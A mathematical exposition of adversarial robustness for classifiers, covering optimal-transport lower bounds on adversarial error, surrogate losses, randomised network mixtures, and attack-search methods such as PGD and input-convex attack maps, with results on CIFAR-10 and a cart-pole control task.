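In the earlier example, the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with variance 1 and means 1 and −1. Under attack, the classifier that predicts +1 for inputs above 0 misclassifies label +1 inputs below ε and label −1 inputs above −ε. Its adversarial error is Q(1 − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

For ε up to 1, no classifier can achieve an adversarial error below Q(1 − ε). An attacker who commits first can move all label +1 inputs left by ε and all label −1 inputs right by ε. The altered classes are normal with means 1 − ε and −1 + ε, and their Bayes error is also Q(1 − ε). In the coupling, this attack corresponds to matching a label −1 input x′ with a label +1 input x′ + 2ε wherever the two shifted densities overlap. Moving each pair to its midpoint, x′ + ε, gives the same shifts for all the matched data.

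| ε | D | Least adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.5 |

At ε = 1, the altered classes coincide. With a larger budget, the attacker should still move each class by only 1. If it moved them by 1.5, the classes would swap sides, and a classifier that reversed its answers would have an error rate of only 0.309.

If label +1 makes up 20% of the data instead, the same translation is still optimal, but the best threshold moves to the right. The lowest achievable error is 0.112 without an attack, rises to 0.186 at ε = 0.5, and reaches its maximum of 0.2 at ε = 1.

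The choice of coupling matters. Matching the data by rank, lowest with lowest, puts every pair at distance 2. This coupling is optimal for the usual transport distances, but for ε below 1 it has no close pairs and gives a bound of 0. The p-Wasserstein distance W_p, the p-th root of the transport cost for d^p, leads to a similar problem. Pydi and Jog derive the bound

least adversarial error ≥ ½[1 − (W_p/2ε)^p]

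and note that such bounds are often too loose to use. Here W_p = 2 for every p ≥ 1. The bound is 0 at ε = 1, where the true value is ½, and at ε = 1.5 it is 0.167 for p = 1 and 0.278 for p = 2.

In several dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues show that a translation remains an optimal attack for two equally common Gaussians with the same covariance, and that some linear classifier is optimal too. The best translation depends on how the budget measures distance. Suppose there are 101 independent features with variance 1, and the label determines the sign of their means. The first has mean ±1 and the other 100 have means ±0.1. If the attacker may change every feature by up to 0.1, it can move the means of the 100 weak features to 0 and reduce the mean of the strong one to ±0.9. This raises the lowest possible error rate from 0.079 to 0.184.

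The best classifier under this attack uses only the strong feature and has an error rate of 0.159 on unaltered data. The best classifier without an attack uses all the features, and its error rate rises from 0.079 to 0.262 under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues point to this as a source of the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, because weak features help on unaltered data but are useless against an attacker who can erase them.

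### Bounds computed from images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to images of two classes at a time. They used 2,000 training images each of classes 3 and 7 from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and horses. They computed the Euclidean (ℓ₂) distance between every two images with different labels, marked the pairs within 2ε, and found the largest matching with a standard assignment algorithm. Under the ℓ∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any pixel, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were largely uninformative.

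Adversarially trained networks had error rates under ℓ₂ attack above the computed minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A lack of separation between the training images can't explain why training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, because the budget that would reduce every classifier to guessing was much larger there than on the other two data sets.

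Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5 on the same three data sets and on SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. On CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and dogs, the bound was still 0 at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the typical budget of 8/255. Every cat in the sample differed from every dog by more than 80/255 in at least one pixel value, so no cat could be matched with a dog.

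They then replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. With the clouds' standard deviation σ* set to half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the bound on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. To compute such bounds, they first matched the original images and then applied the Gaussian coupling within each pair. This gives a lower bound for the blurred distribution, though not necessarily the best one.

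Pydi and Jog conclude that no algorithm can have an adversarial error below 0.25 at this budget, even if its training data includes images with such noise. But the 0.25 bound is for classifying noisy images, and adding noise to the training data doesn't add it to the images the classifier later receives. For the original sample, the bound is still 0.

The noise is also very strong. A bound of 0 at a budget of 3 means every cat in the sample is more than 6 from every dog, so σ* is more than 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise in each one has a standard deviation more than three times the full range. Two clouds separated by the mean distance are a rescaled version of the Gaussian example, with an error rate of 0.159 before any attack, so much of the 0.25 comes from the noise rather than the attacker.

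### More classes and other losses

With three or more classes, the attacker may be able to move several inputs to one point, so matching pairs is not enough. For a finite sample and a hard budget, the multiclass duality theorem gives a linear programme. As in the earlier cross-entropy problem, the unknowns are the guaranteed probabilities of the correct label, and the guarantees in a group of inputs with different labels sum to at most 1 if the attacker can move the whole group to one point. The least adversarial error is 1 minus the largest possible average guarantee.

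The number of groups grows quickly. Four classes with 50 images each have almost 6.8 million groups with at most one image per class, of which 15,000 are pairs. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that ignoring the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound on the error. Dropping constraints can only raise the guarantees and so lower the computed error. If three equally common classes consist of one point each and the attacker can move all three to one place, the least error is ⅔, but the pair constraints alone permit guarantees of ½ and give a bound of ½.

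The dual of this linear programme is a *multimarginal* transport problem, which matches groups drawn from several distributions instead of pairs drawn from two. The attacker's version is the generalised barycentre problem, in which a measure λ must cover every altered class. The smallest such λ equals the mass of the most common label at each point, so its total mass is the accuracy of the best classifier. The attacker looks for altered classes that make this total small.

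García Trillos and García Trillos also computed bounds for the cross-entropy, the loss most often used in training. Since −log v ≥ 1 − v for every probability v, any lower bound for the 0-1 loss also holds for the cross-entropy, but the 0-1 bound can be far too low. In the earlier example with one cat picture and one dog picture, the cross-entropy bound is 0.50 and the 0-1 bound is 0.2.

They connect the two losses through a family with a parameter α ≥ 0,

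ℓ(v,i) = (1 − vᵢ^{1−α})/(1 − α),

which is the 0-1 loss at α = 0 and tends to the cross-entropy as α tends to 1. Under a hard budget, the constraints on the guarantees are the same for every α, and only the objective changes. For α below 1, the optimal classifier may give some labels a probability of exactly 0. For the cross-entropy and for α above 1 it can't, because the loss would be infinite if one of those labels were correct.

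A synthetic test used 20 points from each of three Gaussians in the plane, with means (−2,2), (2,2) and (−2,−2) and variance 1 in each direction. The computed risk rose with the Euclidean budget until the attacker could confuse all three classes completely, where it reached ⅔ for the 0-1 loss and log 3, about 1.10, for the cross-entropy. The optimal classifiers for the two losses differed by more than 0.1 only at points near the boundaries between the groups. A second test applied the method to 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with Euclidean and ℓ∞ budgets. With four equally common classes, the risk can't exceed ¾ for the 0-1 loss or log 4, about 1.39, for the cross-entropy.

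A cross-entropy bound applies to the loss, not the number of errors. For example, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 everywhere makes no errors but has a cross-entropy of 0.51.

### From a sample to the population

Under an exact attack, no classifier has an error rate below the bound on the sample used to compute it. For the population that the images come from, the bound can be too low, and on average it is not too high. Any fixed classifier's adversarial error on a random sample equals its population adversarial error on average, and the least error on that sample is never higher than that classifier's error on it. So the least sample error is, on average, at most the population error of every classifier, and therefore at most the least population error.

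A sample's least error can still exceed the population value by chance, but probably not by much. Replacing one of n independently drawn examples changes the least sample error by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the least sample error exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 4,000 images, the least population error is therefore at least the computed bound minus 0.02, with 95% confidence. So a clearly positive bound on a large random sample implies a positive bound for the population, even for a hard budget.

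A bound of 0 computed from a sample does not imply that the least population error is 0. Adding 3,071 noise features with variance 1 to the Gaussian example gives each input as many values as a CIFAR image. The least population error for a Euclidean budget of 0.5 is still 0.309, because the noise features don't depend on the label. But two random inputs are about 78 apart, so in a sample of any realistic size no pair is within 1, and the computed bound is 0. The bounds of 0 for CIFAR-10 could likewise reflect how sparsely a few thousand images fill a space with 3,072 dimensions.

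Kim and Kwon describe the sampling error more precisely with two central limit theorems for the optimal risk. Their theorems use soft classifiers and penalties such as (d(x,z)/ε)^p with p > 1. In the first theorem, the difference between the sample's optimal risk and its average over samples, multiplied by √n, tends to a normal distribution whose variance is that of the worst-case payoff of a random example against the optimal classifier. This payoff lies between 0 and 1, so for 4,000 examples the standard error is at most about 0.008. The theorem doesn't bound the difference between that average and the population risk, and this difference makes the computed value too low in the example with noise features.

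The second theorem shows that adding the same smooth random noise to the sample and the population removes this problem. If the data's tails are light enough, the risk of the noisy sample is then approximately normally distributed around the risk of the noisy population. This result applies to noisy inputs, as in Pydi and Jog's experiment with Gaussian clouds.

Both theorems require the optimal payoffs to be unique. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove this when each class has a density and a connected support, and the optimal attack leaves some of the data unconfused with the other class. If the attack confuses all the data, one can raise the payoffs for one class by a constant and lower those for the other without changing the optimal value. This shift would change the variance in the theorem, so the formula no longer gives a definite answer. The same ambiguity is harmless in ordinary transport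 problems, where researchers usually sample the two distributions separately. It matters here because one sample supplies both classes, so a larger share of one label means a smaller share of the other.

The theorems do not cover the hard budget because the optimal risk can jump, as described earlier. But Kim and Kwon show that these jumps go in only one direction. If a sequence of distributions converges, the optimal risk of the limit is at least as high as any limit point of the optimal risks along the sequence. For growing samples, this agrees with the argument that the computed bound is too low on average.

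The excess risk of the sample's optimal classifier is how much worse it does on the population than the best classifier. With n examples in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times n^(−1/d), under assumptions on the penalty and a finite third moment. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many examples, which is a 925-digit number for 3,072 pixel values. If the data is bounded and concentrates near a set of lower dimension, a number k slightly above that dimension replaces d. With k = 20, halving the leading term still takes about a million times as many examples. These are upper bounds, so a classifier may learn faster in practice.

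### Does attacking a surrogate loss also attack the error?

Attackers and defenders usually work with a surrogate loss because the error count has no useful gradient. When a two-class classifier's score is known and the attacker has a hard perturbation budget, an attack that exactly maximises the surrogate also maximises the error. For an input with label +1 and a loss that decreases with the score, the attacker maximises the loss by moving the input to the reachable point with the lowest score. If any reachable point has a score of the wrong sign, this one does, so the attack causes an error whenever one is possible.

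With three classes this can fail. Suppose the true label is the first one, and the attacker can reach two points where the classifier's label probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.55, 0). The cross-entropy is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first point, even though the classifier is correct there and makes an error only at the second.

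A similar result holds for committed attacks in the two-class game. The attack that Frank and Niles-Weed found to be optimal for a whole class of surrogates moves each input to where α̂ most favours the wrong label. It therefore causes the classifier that answers +1 where α̂ > ½ to err on every input where an attacker could make it err. That classifier is also a best reply to the attack, so the attack is optimal for the error count too. Frank states as a theorem that such a shared attack exists in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*.

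An attack that is optimal for the error count need not be optimal for a surrogate loss. Suppose label +1 has mass 0.4 at each of two points, label −1 has mass 0.2 halfway between them, and the budget lets the attacker move the middle mass to either point. Moving it all to one point and splitting it evenly both force an error rate of 0.2. Under the logistic loss, moving it all to one point forces a risk of 0.38, while splitting it forces 0.50.

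A low surrogate risk under attack guarantees a low adversarial error. Every error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the adversarial error never exceeds the adversarial hinge risk. For the logistic loss, the same holds after dividing the risk by log 2. But the guarantee is not tight. Since the hinge loss has Φ(α) = 2 min(α, 1 − α), its optimal risk under a hard budget is exactly twice the least adversarial error. In the Gaussian example at ε = 0.5, a classifier with the lowest possible hinge risk, 0.617, has an adversarial error of 0.309.

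Whether minimising the surrogate also minimises the error depends on the data. No convex loss meets Frank and Niles-Weed's criterion for a guarantee over all distributions, Φ(½) < L(0), but a convex loss can still succeed on particular distributions. For a convex loss and classes with densities, Frank proves that minimising the surrogate risk under attack minimises the adversarial error exactly when the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The Gaussian example meets this condition for ε < 1. At ε = 0.5, therefore, any sequence of scores whose logistic risk under attack approaches the minimum has an adversarial error that approaches 0.309.

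At ε = 1 this fails the same way it did in the earlier example with two identical uniform classes. If the score alternates between 1/n and −1/n on intervals of length 1, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum for any convex loss as n grows, but the adversarial error stays at 1, twice that of a constant classifier.

The nonconvex loss L(t) = min(1, max(0, 1 − t)) rules out such sequences. It satisfies the criterion because Φ(½) = ½ and L(0) = 1. Scores near zero have a loss close to 1 for both labels, and the alternating scores have a risk of 1 under attack, whereas the constant score 1 has a risk of ½. A sequence of scores that approaches the minimum therefore can't stay close to zero everywhere.

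## How much survives with neural networks and approximate attacks?

The pointwise formula applies to a fixed score function, such as a trained neural network. If the network's activation functions are continuous, so is its score, and under a hard budget some attack map still does as well as any attack plan. But restricting the classifier to networks of one architecture can open a gap between the upper and lower values. The attacker also has to search numerically for each point's best destination, and the search often stops at a worse one.

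### A gap that comes from the family

In the three-point example from Meunier and colleagues, the learner has only two classifiers, h₁(x) = −x − ½ and h₂(x) = x − ½. The attacker moves both outer points to 0, where both classifiers misclassify them, and only has to decide where to send the middle point, which holds half of the data.

| Middle point goes to | Error rate of h₁ | Error rate of h₂ | Error rate of a fair coin toss between them |
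|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| half to each | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |

If the classifier uses a single score, the attacker can choose the row in which that score is always wrong. Choosing between the two scores with a fair coin toss keeps the error rate at ¾ in every row. Any other probability is worse, because using h₁ with probability p gives a worst-case error rate of ½ + ½·max(p, 1 − p). An attacker who commits first does best with the last row, since either of the other rows guarantees an error rate of only ½.

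The gap arises because the family is small, and it closes at ½ once the family includes a constant score. The constant score −½ is the average of h₁ and h₂, so averaging their outputs gives an error rate of ½ here, whereas choosing between them at random gives ¾.

### What a random choice restores

Let Θ be a set of classifier parameters, such as all possible weights of one network architecture. The classifier picks a distribution μ on Θ and draws its parameters θ from μ for each input. The attacker picks a distribution Q of altered, labelled data that it can reach within a hard budget. Meunier and colleagues prove that

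inf_μ max_Q E[ℓ(θ,(x,y))] = max_Q inf_μ E[ℓ(θ,(x,y))],

where θ follows μ and (x,y) follows Q. The assumptions are the same as for their pointwise formula. The loss doesn't have to be convex in θ, because its expectation is linear in μ regardless. It is also linear in Q, and the permitted distributions Q form a compact convex set, so a minimax theorem by Ky Fan applies. An optimal committed attack always exists. An optimal μ exists if Θ is finite, for example, but in general the classifier may only be able to come arbitrarily close.

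Once the attack is fixed, a randomised classifier can't do better than the best single classifier, so the lower value is the same with or without randomisation. The duality gap for single classifiers therefore equals the gain from randomising the classifier, which is 1 − ¾ = ¼ in the example. Meunier and colleagues leave open exactly when this gain is positive. They also show that the gap is zero without randomisation if Θ is convex and the loss is convex in θ, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights.

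The attacker may know μ, but the gain depends on the attacker not knowing which θ the classifier will draw for the altered input. If the attacker knew θ, the error rate in the example would go back to 1.

Pinot and colleagues had earlier proposed building a mixture by finding the best attack on a classifier and adding the best reply to that attack. In the example, the best attack on h₁ swaps the points 0 and −1. On the altered data, h₂ errs only on the quarter of the data now at 0 with label +1, so this method pairs h₁ with h₂. They prove for their penalised game that, when the attacker uses maps, some mixture outperforms any given deterministic classifier. The restriction to maps doesn't weaken the attacker here, because randomising gives it no advantage against a known mixture.

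A deterministic classifier can keep some of the benefit of randomisation. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) starts from a classifier that adds random noise to its input, fixes t draws of the noise in advance, and takes a majority vote over them. If t is of the order of the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, the vote's adversarial loss is, with high probability, closely related to that of the random classifier. To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose that the random classifier errs with probability at most ¼ on each of a million altered versions of an image. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote errs on a given version with probability at most e^(−t/8), so 148 draws are enough to get all million right with probability at least 99%. An image with 3,072 pixel values that can each change by up to 8 steps either way has 17^3072 altered versions, for which the same bound requires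 about 70,000 draws.

A majority vote can't replace the coin toss between h₁ and h₂. The two scores disagree at −1 and at 1, and each is wrong half the time, so a vote over an odd number of draws reproduces whichever score was drawn more often, with an error rate of 1.

### Mixtures of trained networks

For a fixed list of L classifiers, the adversarial risk is a convex function of their probabilities in the mixture. Meunier and colleagues minimise it by repeatedly attacking the current mixture and shifting probability away from the classifiers with the highest loss on the attacked data. After T rounds, the best mixture found is within

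2δ + 2M√(L/T)

of the optimum, where M bounds the loss and δ is the error in the losses that the attack supplies. With two classifiers and M = 1, the second term falls to 0.01 after 80,000 rounds. Further rounds don't reduce the first term, and computing an exact attack is usually NP-hard.

They tried this on points in the plane, with one class centred at the origin and the other split between two clusters at (−3,0) and (3,0). The family consisted of ten random linear classifiers, and the attacker chose the worst of 1,000 random points in each ball. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. As in the three-point example, a single line can't separate the middle class from both clusters.

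For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18s, a standard image network with 18 layers, by alternately updating the networks and their probabilities. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. In every case the mixture was more than 1% more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The evidence is thin, since each figure is the better of only two runs. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and Meunier and colleagues say that the amount of computation required makes precise conclusions difficult. The gain also doesn't measure the duality gap, because neither the networks nor the attacks were optimal.

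*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* argues that this training procedure has no guarantee of finding an equilibrium and may become less efficient as the mixture grows. Its alternative, FRAT, updates the weights of every network by gradient descent and multiplies each network's probability by a factor that is larger for networks with lower loss. The attacker responds to the average of all the mixtures so far, using gradient steps with added Gaussian noise to sample from a smoothed best response. In continuous time, the process approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/T under mild assumptions. This theorem lets the classifier use any distribution over weights, but the algorithm uses a fixed number of networks and discrete steps. The paper reports that FRAT was efficient on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

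### Searching for the best destination

Write ℓ(z) for the loss of a fixed network at z, with the true label held fixed. Under a penalty of λ|x − z|², the usual way to approximate the best destination S(x) is gradient ascent. The search starts at z₀ = x and repeats

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η[∇ℓ(zₜ) − 2λ(zₜ − x)]

with a small step size η. Under a hard budget, the search drops the penalty and instead projects each new point back onto the ball around x. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, although it climbs the loss. Training then holds the altered inputs fixed and takes a gradient step in the network's weights.

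Sinha and colleagues gave a condition under which ascent finds the exact answer. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance. Then the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most β, while the penalty curves the payoff downwards at 2λ. If λ > β/2, the payoff is strictly concave, so ascent with small enough steps reaches its single maximum.

The condition also weakens the attacker by limiting how far it can move a point. At the best destination z, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the movement penalty, so ∇ℓ(z) = 2λ(z − x). If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, no move is longer than L/(2λ), which the condition keeps below L/β. For example, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−kz)) of a one-dimensional score with slope k has slope at most k and curvature at most k²/4. The condition then requires λ > k²/8, so every move is shorter than 4/k.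 This limit shrinks as the classifier gets steeper, and at k = 100 it is 0.04.

For deep networks, β is usually unknown and probably very large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even computing L exactly is NP-hard and that loose upper bounds reach about a million for standard architectures such as AlexNet. A penalty large enough to satisfy the condition would keep the altered inputs so close to the originals that adversarial training would be nearly the same as ordinary training. Useful values of λ are much smaller, and with them ascent may stop at a local maximum.

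Call the difference between the exact penalised risk and the payoff of the map actually found the *shortfall*. If the loss is convex in the weights with gradients of size at most G, and training starts at distance D from an optimum, then H gradient steps of a suitable size give average weights whose adversarial risk exceeds the minimum by at most

GD/√H + average shortfall.

Longer training shrinks only the first term. The bound doesn't cover neural networks because their loss isn't convex in the weights, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect something similar near a local minimum.

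### Crossed moves

The exact best destinations of different inputs are related, even though each solves its own problem. Take inputs x₁, …, x_k with the same label and any permutation σ of their indices. Because S(xᵢ) is a best destination for xᵢ, it is at least as good as the destination of x_σ(i):

ℓ(S(xᵢ)) − λ|S(xᵢ) − xᵢ|² ≥ ℓ(S(x_σ(i))) − λ|S(x_σ(i)) − xᵢ|².

Summing over i puts every loss once on each side, so the losses cancel and leave

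Σᵢ |S(xᵢ) − xᵢ|² ≤ Σᵢ |S(x_σ(i)) − xᵢ|².

A map with this property for every choice of inputs and permutation is *cyclically monotone*, so no exchange of destinations reduces the total squared distance. On a line, such a map preserves order. For two inputs in any dimension, the condition is (S(x₁) − S(x₂))·(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0.

The cancellation needs a common loss function, so it works only among inputs with the same label. For example, let the score be 10z − 5, with the logistic loss and a cost of 4|x − z|². The optimal attack moves an input at 0 with label −1 to about 1.25 and an input at 1 with label +1 to about −0.25, so the two moves cross.

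Crossed moves within a label move the data farther than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measure this excess with the *Monge gap*, the mean squared distance that a map moves the data minus the smallest mean squared distance that would produce the same altered data. They prove that the shortfall is at least λ times this gap, because a plan that produces the same altered data with less movement has the same loss. This is only a lower bound, so the shortfall can be large even when the gap is zero, as it is for a map that leaves every input in place.

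In two dimensions, running ascent separately from each input can move two inputs past each other. In an example from the paper with λ = 3, the loss has two horizontal ridges, one of height 200 centred at (6,2) and the other of height 500 centred at (−6,−2). Ascent from (−1,1) climbs the nearer, lower ridge and stops at (2.17, 1.98), while ascent from (1,−1) climbs the higher ridge and stops at (−3.96, −2.00).

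| Assignment of destinations | Payoff at (−1,1) | Payoff at (1,−1) | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ascent | 126 | 392 | 259 |
| Exchange the two destinations | 415 | 128 | 272 |
| Send both inputs to (−3.96, −2.00) | 415 | 392 | 403 |

The exchange recovers the wasted transport, a gain of about 13. Sending both inputs to the higher ridge gains about 145, so here the Monge gap measures less than a tenth of the shortfall.

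With small enough steps, two ascent searches on a line never cross. If they met, the penalty would pull the one that started further right back to the right of the other. But preserving their order doesn't guarantee a good attack. In the earlier hinge example with score 4z − 2 and cost 10(x − z)², ascent from 0.8 never leaves the flat part of the loss.

### Reassignment and convex networks

*Multi-start particle ascent*, the first of two algorithms in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, lets inputs share what their searches find. It works on a batch of training inputs:

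1. Start with the inputs themselves as the pool of candidate destinations.
2. Give each input the candidate in the pool with the highest payoff for that input.
3. Improve each input's candidate by several steps of gradient ascent, and return to step 2 with the new pool.
4. After the last round, reassign once more and update the classifier on the altered inputs.

In the hinge example, suppose the batch contains inputs at 0.7 and 0.8. Moving the second input to 0.7 raises its loss by 0.2 and adds a transport penalty of 0.1, so the first reassignment moves it off the flat part of the loss. Ascent then moves it to its best destination, 0.6. After the final reassignment, no input can increase its loss minus penalty by switching to another input's destination. Summing these inequalities as before shows that the map is cyclically monotone on the batch, again provided that all inputs share the same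 loss function.

If the data has a density that is positive everywhere and the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, the algorithm's shortfall falls below any given tolerance with probability tending to 1 as the batch grows, because almost every best destination then has another input close to it. But in m dimensions, the required batch size grows at least as fast as the tolerance to the power −m/2. For 3,072 pixel values, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies this lower bound by 10^1536. With a small batch, the algorithm can do worse than separate ascent, because the first reassignment may move an input off the slope of a higher peak. Running ascent first would prevent this but lose the guarantee for large batches, and it gave a larger shortfall in the paper's experiments.

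The second algorithm learns one attack map for all inputs. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient (or a subgradient) of a convex function, as in Brenier's theorem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore train an *input-convex neural network*, which has positive weights between its layers and convex, increasing activation functions, making its output convex in its input. They use the gradient of that output as the attack map, so the map is cyclically monotone for any allowed weights. Unlike the result of reassignment, it also applies to inputs outside the batch.

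### Results on images

The CIFAR-10 experiment took a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images and trained it adversarially for another 50 epochs, with λ = 30 for the penalised methods. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The attacks had a Euclidean budget of 0.5. AutoAttack is a collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, because a network can resist PGD merely by having uninformative gradients. The last column gives the average accuracy under artificial corruptions such as blur and noise.

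| Attack used in training | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | 81.92 |
| separate ascent, penalty | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 79.20 |
| PGD, hard budget | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 79.89 |
| sampling from a smoothed attack (SDRO) | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 79.41 |
| sampling from a smoothed attack (WFR) | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 81.10 |
| unconstrained network | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 77.26 |
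| ascent with reassignment | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 83.23 |
| convex network | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 82.77 |

The convex network improved accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 9 points over separate ascent and took about three times as long to train. Since AutoAttack is approximate, the accuracies measured with it are upper limits on accuracy under an exact attack. On two newer sets of natural test images, ordinary training still did best, with accuracies of 87.12% and 83.14%, compared with 82.56% and 80.12% for the convex network.

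Cyclical monotonicity probably does not explain the improvement. If no move is longer than r and all inputs are at least 2r apart, no exchange of destinations can shorten the total, so every such map is cyclically monotone on the data. In the CIFAR-10 sample that Pydi and Jog used, every cat was more than 6 from every dog. With λ = 30, a move of length 6 has a penalty of 1,080, whereas a uniform guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. If the penalty in the experiment applied to pixel values on the same scale, reassignment would almost never have moved an image to another image's destination. Separate ascent also used 20 adaptive steps, while the version with reassignment used 30 steps of preset size, which may account for some of the difference.

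The measured Monge gaps support the same conclusion. Separate ascent had a gap of 0.0008, which puts the guaranteed shortfall at no more than 0.024, since the estimation method can only overstate the gap. WFR, one of the sampling methods, had a gap seven times larger but was still slightly more accurate under attack. The capacity of the convex network mattered more. Reducing the rank of the quadratic term in its last layer from 512 to 16 lowered the accuracy under PGD from 58.11% to 47.56%, below separate ascent, although the map remained cyclically monotone.

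In another test, a convex-network attack trained against one ResNet-18 fooled it on 2,336 of 9,085 images. Of these altered images, 82% to 91% also fooled each of four other ResNet-18s, and 73% to 81% fooled each of four vision transformers, which have a different architecture. The eight other networks misclassified 43% to 58% of all the altered images, so the overlap is larger than expected by chance. This overlap fits Frank and Niles-Weed's conjecture that transfer attacks reflect the data more than the particular model, but some images may be hard for every network.

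### Results on a control task

The same reduction applies when the loss doesn't come from a classifier. In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The attacker alters the pole's mass and length, and the loss is minus the expected number of steps before the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran each trained controller 1,000 times, for at most 1,000 steps each time. The table gives the mean number of steps for λ = 1.

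| Attack used in training | Original setting | Heavier pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 186 | 179 | 158 |
| separate ascent, penalty | 342 | 279 | 238 |
| ascent, hard budget | 345 | 286 | 244 |
| sampling from a smoothed attack (WFR) | 435 | 338 | 287 |
| ascent with reassignment | 570 | 426 | 340 |
| convex network | 829 | 725 | 473 |

The convex network ranked first and reassignment second in all seven test settings, and also for λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The standard errors were below 9 steps, but they come from repeated runs of one trained controller, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

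Reassignment can help much more here than on images. The poles vary only in mass and length, so a batch of 64 covers the permitted range fairly densely. The experiment also rescales both quantities so that moving a pole across the whole range of mass and length adds a penalty of only 2, while the loss can change by hundreds of steps. Reassignment can therefore move an input stuck at a local maximum to a much worse pole elsewhere in the batch with almost no penalty.
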